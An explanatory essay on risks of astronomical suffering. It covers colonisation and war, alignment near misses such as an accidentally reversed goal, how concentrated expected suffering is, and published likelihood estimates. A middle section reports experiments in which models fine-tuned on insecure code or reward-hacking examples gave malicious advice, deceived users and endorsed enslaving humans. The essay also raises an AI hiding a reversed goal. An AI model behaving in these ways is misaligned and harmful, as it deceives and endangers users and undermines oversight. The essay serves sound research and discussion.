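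It works better for the solar system than for other stars. Gottlieb estimates from an analysis of historical empires that a government could control territory out to about six light-months. That includes Mars but not the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, which is 4.2 light-years away.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so beings that no longer evolve in that way, such as uploaded minds that copy themselves, should lose it. He also thinks long-lived beings could manage delays of years or decades, much as ancient empires did. The argument about aggression is incomplete, because AIs without inherited aggression could still fight for any of the reasons Clifton gives.

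Even if Torres is right about war, a war is not necessarily an s-risk. Torres mainly concludes that colonization could make human extinction more likely, and a weapon that killed everyone instantly would cause relatively little suffering. War would belong near the top of this ranking only if it left enormous numbers of victims alive and in pain, perhaps as captives or as hostages whom one side tortures to put pressure on the other.

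### Alignment and near misses

DiGiovanni argues that AI alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent most of these outcomes.

Alignment isn't sufficient because an aligned AI would serve a sadist as faithfully as it would anyone else. AIs with decent owners could also fight each other, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* introduces research on how aligned AIs might enter conflicts that their overseers wouldn't endorse. Some alignment measures could backfire. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal.

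Alignment is also not necessary to prevent the worst deliberate harm, because a misaligned AI would probably be indifferent to suffering. It might kill everyone without wanting to hurt anyone, although it could cause a lot of suffering as a by-product. Preventing the worst deliberate harm might require only rough control over a few dispositions, such as spite or a willingness to make reckless commitments. DiGiovanni thinks this could be easier than solving alignment completely.

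Getting alignment almost right could be more dangerous than getting it badly wrong. To make an AI reduce suffering, developers have to give suffering weight in its decisions, and a small error could then reverse the goal. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no such goal to reverse. A harmless reversal happened in 2019, when OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made them train it to produce as much of that text as possible. In another kind of near miss, an AI with the goal of creating happy minds has a mistaken concept of happiness and fills the universe with minds that suffer.

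The 2019 bug shows that developers can reverse an AI's goal by accident. It is weaker evidence that they would miss the same mistake in a far more powerful system, where it should be obvious unless the AI concealed it or acted too quickly for anyone to respond.

Near misses fit Baumann's typology badly. DiGiovanni lists them as agential, since an AI with a reversed goal wants suffering, but no human intended the harm. If the AI is instead wrong about what happiness is, it doesn't intend the harm either. Two people who agree on the probability of every scenario could therefore still disagree about whether agential or incidental s-risks are worse, just because they classify near misses differently.

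### Experiments on harmful dispositions in AI models

For a long time, the main reason to think AIs might become spiteful was an analogy with evolution. If success depends on beating a rival, hurting the rival can be as useful as helping yourself, so natural selection can favour animals that harm their rivals. Clifton warns that developers could create the same pressure by selecting the AIs that score best relative to their opponents. Clifton considers pure spite "quite unlikely", but even a mildly spiteful AI would be quicker to fight, because its opponent's losses would partly make up for its own.

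Experiments on language models have since shown another way bad dispositions can arise. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, as many as 50% of responses were misaligned. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In their earlier work, it disappeared if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent reason for writing the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

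Later experiments got similar results from data that looked harmless. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a flawed scoring rule. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after it was trained to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

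*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Training a model to sabotage code may shift it towards the sort of character who would do that, including that character's other traits. An AI could become cruel in the same way, without anyone rewarding cruelty.

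These results weaken the argument that deliberate harm is unlikely because few developers would build a malicious AI. But they can't be used to estimate the probability of an s-risk. The percentages come from altered models answering selected test questions, so they don't show how often ordinary models have bad motives. A model that produces text about enslaving humans may be pursuing power more than suffering, or may have no stable goal, and the models trained on insecure code sometimes behaved well. To cause an s-risk, an AI would have to keep a harmful motive while gaining enormous power. Researchers have also found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction openly asking for the bad trait to the training examples, and the model shows much less of the trait when they later leave the instruction out.

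The Center on Long-Term Risk has broadened its work in this direction. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, described its main concern as suffering that AIs deliberately create during conflict with each other. In the center's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Niels Warncke added motives that could operate outside conflict, including sadism, spite and a desire to punish. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* included plans to hire one to three more researchers for this work in 2026 and to turn its ideas for safer bargaining into practical requests to AI companies.

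Warncke also writes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely", and gives this as a reason to study something that should be useful in many scenarios. The Center's priorities are therefore better evidence of what its researchers think they can usefully study now than of which s-risk they think is most likely.

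## Whether a few worst cases dominate, and what the estimates say

The main reasons to prioritise incidental s-risks are that they are more likely and would have many victims. Deliberate harm is less likely but would be far worse. Which matters more depends partly on how concentrated expected suffering is. If most of it comes from a few rare futures, an improbable risk can still be the largest. If many ordinary futures each contribute a share, incidental suffering matters more, because suffering would be a by-product in most of them. Even if a few futures dominate, incidental suffering could still be the larger risk, because the worst futures could be ones in which an indifferent civilisation runs an enormous number of suffering minds.

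Baumann calls the view that a few futures hold most expected suffering the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* he suggests several tests for it. One is whether the worst 1% of futures, measured by probability, hold more than 50% of expected suffering, and another is whether the worst 5% hold more than 80%. He also suggests the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and approaches 1 as a tiny share of futures comes to hold all of it. The hypothesis would require at least 0.75, while Baumann puts the figure for global income between 0.61 and 0.68. He admits that the cutoffs are arbitrary.

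The result also depends on what counts as a future. If futures are compared by how much suffering eventually occurs, the amounts may look very unequal just because nobody knows how big the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. Baumann therefore prefers to compare states of the world at one point in time, such as when civilisation has settled into a stable form. A state includes which values are powerful, how well the main actors cooperate and what technology they have. Baumann assigns each state the amount of suffering one would expect from it today, averaged over unknowns such as the size of the universe. This averaging makes the extremes less extreme, so the hypothesis is harder to satisfy.

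### How much the worst 1% would hold

Baumann finds it plausible that the amount of future suffering is a product of many independent factors, such as the degree of conflict. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so the amount of suffering would then follow a lognormal distribution. Its spread is measured by σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the amount of suffering. A future one standard deviation worse than the median has about 2.7 times as much suffering as the median if σ = 1, and about 20 times as much if σ = 3.

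Baumann gives the formula for the Gini coefficient but doesn't calculate what share of total suffering the worst futures would contain. One can calculate it by weighting each future by its suffering, which shifts the bell curve σ standard deviations towards the bad end. The worst 1% of futures then contain Φ(σ − 2.326) of the total, and the worst 5% contain Φ(σ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

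| σ | Share held by the worst 1% | Share held by the worst 5% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 0.97 |

The hypothesis passes the Gini test once σ reaches about 1.6, the 1% test at about 2.3, and the 5% test at about 2.5. At σ = 2 it passes only the Gini test, so two people who agree on σ could still disagree about whether extreme outcomes dominate if they use different tests.

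Nobody has measured σ. Baumann doubts that expected suffering differs by more than about a factor of a million between states of the world. How much concentration this implies depends on what the range covers. If it covers the middle 95% of futures, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% account for about 88% of expected suffering. If it covers three standard deviations either side of the median, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1% account for about 49%, just short of Baumann's threshold.

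The result is just as sensitive to the factors behind σ. Suppose there are ten independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution. If a change of one standard deviation in any of them doubles the suffering, the worst 1% of cases account for about 45% of the suffering. If it triples the suffering, they account for about 87%. The bell curve is also a poor approximation in the tails, where the worst cases lie. If each factor could only double or halve the suffering, with equal probability, the worst 1% would account for about 36% instead of 45%. The factors probably aren't independent, though. For example, a malevolent dictator makes war more likely, and links like this increase σ.

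The lognormal model also leaves out futures with no suffering, such as those in which all sentient life dies out. Suppose 90% of futures contain almost no suffering and the rest follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1. The worst 1% of all futures are then the worst 10% of the rest, and they account for 39% of expected suffering, compared with 9% if every future followed that distribution. So a high chance of a future with almost no suffering could make expected suffering look concentrated even if none of the bad futures stood out from the others.

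### Wars, disasters and crime

Because there is so little direct evidence, Baumann looks at whether extreme cases dominate within other kinds of harm. The evidence that they do is strongest for war, where casualties seem to follow a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail than a lognormal one. If both distributions have a Gini coefficient of 0.75, the worst 1% of cases account for about 24% of the total in the lognormal and about 52% in the Pareto.

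Researchers often use heavy-tailed distributions for natural disasters too. Focusing on severe disasters seems right, but Baumann observes that people don't organise their efforts around the most extreme ones imaginable, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. Murder is far worse than theft, and police forces spend a large part of their budgets, but not all, on the worst crimes. Some people think factory farming is by far the largest source of present-day suffering caused by humans. Baumann isn't sure, because industrial fishing, insect farming and accidental harm to animals may also be very large sources.

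He concludes that common sense moderately supports focusing on extreme cases, and that the arguments for treating future suffering differently aren't strong. One such argument is that people have already identified mechanisms for extreme suffering, such as threats, but he doubts that anyone will carry out large-scale threats. He recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

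These comparisons are only weak evidence about σ. Police budgets and disaster plans reflect what people pay attention to and what they think they can prevent, which may differ from where most of the harm is. The war data are more relevant because they measure the harm itself, but they cover only wars on one planet, fought by people with similar bodies and limited weapons.

DiGiovanni puts more weight on the worst cases. He argues that improving a worst-case future until it is typical would prevent many times more suffering than removing all the suffering from a typical one. In the lognormal model with σ = 2, a future at the 99th percentile has about 105 times as much suffering as the median, so the first change would prevent about 104 times as much suffering as the second. He also expects later generations to deal with familiar causes of suffering, such as disease and poverty, without much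 help from people today. But his argument requires people to have some influence over the worst futures, and Baumann warns that those futures may be so bad because suffering in them is hard to prevent.

Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite average, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the expected total comes from the worst 1% of outcomes. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the evidence supports a distribution for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined, and proposes an extension of expected value theory to deal with this. The argument concerns good and bad outcomes together, so it doesn't show that expected suffering alone is infinite, but it does make it less safe to assume that expected suffering is finite.

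### A heavy tail can hold many different risks

Even if the worst 1% of futures hold most expected suffering, they may have little in common. Baumann's colleague Magnus Vinding makes this point in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. For comparison, the richest 1% of Americans held 35% of the country's wealth in 2007 and the next 4% held another 27%, close to the shares in the lognormal distribution with σ = 2. But the richest 1% were about three million people who had made their money in many different industries.

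Word frequencies are even more unequal. In the Brown Corpus, a large sample of American English, "the" makes up about 7% of the words and "of" another 3.5%. Just 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of the text. If sources of suffering followed the same pattern, addressing half of the expected suffering would still mean working on 135 problems. Vinding thinks a heavy tail is a good reason to ignore the smallest sources of suffering, but not to concentrate on one or two of the largest.

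He adds that a broad strategy could prevent more suffering than a narrow one even if it did less about the very worst risks. Some actions, such as persuading more people to care about suffering, might help with many risks at once. There may also be ways to reduce many individual risks with few resources, and a narrow strategy would miss most of them.

This is a strong argument against naming a single scenario as the largest s-risk, but a weaker one against ranking the three types. The most common English words mostly belong to one broad class, grammatical words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Similarly, 135 separate sources of suffering could be nearly all incidental or nearly all agential. Vinding's examples also concern sources of suffering, whereas Baumann's tests concern whole futures, and one terrible future could contain many sources.

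### Risks that nobody has imagined

Vinding also compares choosing a priority to drawing the longest of a hundred tickets. If the choice relies heavily on speculation, it will probably be wrong, and the worst source of suffering may be one that people now consider minor or haven't thought of. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that some s-risks are still unknown because they would depend on technologies that don't exist yet.

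History offers some support. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding suspects that an average German in 1900 would have given a very low probability to the atrocities their country committed four decades later. Germany was already a colonial power with widespread antisemitism, but historians still ask why the disaster was so hard to foresee.

His other examples concern animals. Lewis Gompertz in 1824 and J. Howard Moore in 1906 argued against exploiting animals and expected attitudes to improve. Moore predicted that his views would one day "represent Public Opinion and Law". Neither seems to have foreseen factory farming, which made the treatment of animals much worse in the following century. Vinding's earliest case is Shantideva, a Buddhist monk who advocated compassion for all sentient beings around the year 700. Some 1,300 years later, most people still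 don't live by that ideal, so good arguments may spread too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

Like the precedents for incidental s-risks, these cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often people underestimate disasters. People have also feared disasters that never came, such as a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The cases also don't favour either main type of s-risk, since the Holocaust was deliberate and the suffering in factory farms is a by-product.

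Unknown risks could easily reverse a ranking of known ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unknown risks account for half of expected suffering, known incidental risks for 30% and known agential risks for 20%. If 60% of the unknown suffering were agential and the rest incidental, the two types would tie. A large unknown share should therefore lower confidence in any ranking, but it doesn't favour a particular type unless there is some reason to think that unknown risks differ from known ones.

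### Ranking risk factors instead of scenarios

One response is to look for conditions that would make many scenarios more likely or more severe, instead of guessing at individual scenarios. Baumann tried this in 2019 in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, borrowing the idea from disaster prevention. For example, weak government can make the damage from an earthquake much worse, even though it doesn't cause the earthquake.

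He proposes four factors. Advanced technology, especially for space colonisation, would give civilisation the capacity to cause astronomical suffering. Lack of effort to prevent s-risks could come from ignorance, indifference or an arms race in which anyone who is careful risks falling behind. Inadequate security and law enforcement would leave bad actors free to do harm. Polarised values would make compromise harder and conflict more likely.

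Military defence might be a danger as well as a protection. A power that could defend its territory perfectly would be safe from invasion, but nobody could stop it from torturing the minds inside. Baumann thinks strong defence may be an even bigger concern than strong offence, at least for s-risks.

He guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because good conditions in one area can partly make up for bad conditions in another. For example, if few people cared about suffering but the political system produced fair compromises, that small minority might still secure preventive measures that require few resources. If each factor tripled expected suffering, a world with all four would have 27 times as much as a world with one. The same kind of multiplication produces a lognormal distribution, so thinking about risk factors is compatible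 with the idea that extreme outcomes dominate. It suggests that the worst futures are those in which several risk factors occur together.

The approach works even if nobody can predict the exact scenario, but Baumann doesn't estimate how likely each factor is or rank the four by importance. He lists their likelihood as a question for further research. Some factors also affect the types of s-risk differently. Greater compassion should reduce incidental and natural s-risks, but Baumann warns that it might increase agential ones, presumably because threats to cause suffering only work on those who care about it.

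### How likely an s-risk is

Several writers have judged the overall likelihood of s-risks, usually in words rather than numbers. The earliest judgement here is Althaus and Gloor's, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, is more sceptical in its 2022 profile of s-risks.

| Source | What it judges | Judgement | Basis |
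|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor, 2016 | At least one scenario of astronomical suffering | "May be fairly high" | Many possible routes, the suffering of wild animals, unknown risks |
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | "Not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk" | Both depend on advanced AI, and suffering needs no evil intent |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018 | Future agents largely wanting the opposite of what we would want after reflection | "Fairly unlikely" | Most possible goals are unrelated to ours, and few people want others to suffer |
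| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Vastly more suffering than on Earth so far | A real possibility | Many more individuals leading varied lives |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Outcomes worse than human extinction | "Very low", and much lower than extinction | A guess |
| Baumann's book, 2022 | S-risks as a whole | At least one in a thousand | Personal judgement |
| DiGiovanni, 2023 | The worst s-risks | "Much less likely than" extinction | No direct evidence of them, and most agents have other goals |

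Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different thresholds for how bad an outcome must be. A huge, mostly happy civilisation with a small miserable minority could be an s-risk by Daniel's definition, but most people wouldn't call it worse than extinction. DiGiovanni's judgement concerns only the worst s-risks, so it is compatible with Althaus and Gloor's view that some s-risk is fairly likely.

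Daniel's estimate would probably be higher than that of 80,000 Hours even if both used the same threshold, because his talk describes s-risks as worse than extinction. His argument that s-risks need little beyond the technologies behind AI extinction risk shows that the two risks share some preconditions, but not that they are similarly likely, because an AI that killed everyone might then create few or no suffering minds.

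Whether a future is worse than extinction is also partly a moral judgement. In an online question-and-answer session in 2020, Baumann described Althaus's suggestion to distinguish how much weight someone gives to suffering relative to happiness from the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect. If a future had 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, someone who weighs the two equally would much prefer it to extinction, while someone who gives suffering 1,000 times the weight would prefer extinction. These two people could agree on how likely every possible future is and still disagree about how likely an outcome worse than extinction is.

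Both sides also appeal to psychology. Althaus and Gloor cite experiments in which people judged that at least one of several events was less likely to happen than a single event on the list, which cannot be true. People who make this mistake would underestimate a risk that could come about in many ways. But vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, so known biases don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

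Few numerical estimates exist, and most are for other questions. Tomasik gives a 70% chance that colonization would cause any net increase in suffering, and the surveys and forecasts of digital minds don't estimate the chance of an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor say some prominent effective altruists expect future happiness to outweigh suffering by a million to one. They reject this ratio because they think it makes too little allowance for unknown risks, though they agree that happiness will probably outweigh suffering in expectation if one weighs the two equally.

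Baumann gave no probability in his 2020 answers. He said that s-risks vary in severity by many orders of magnitude, which a single threshold hides, and that he still considered it an open question whether to focus on the worst cases. Apart from moral disagreements, he said, the most likely reasons s-risks might not be worth working on were that they might prove too unlikely, or too far in the future to influence, though he didn't believe either.

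Nobody appears to have published an estimate that divides the probability of an s-risk, or the expected suffering, between incidental, agential and natural risks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz come closest. They assume in a footnote that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals that match our considered values as on goals directly opposed to them, and they label the inputs "wild guesses". The ratio leaves out suffering that agents cause as a by-product, so it can't be used to compare incidental and agential risks. They also write that most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures under "indifferent or malicious agents", which groups incidental and deliberate harm together.
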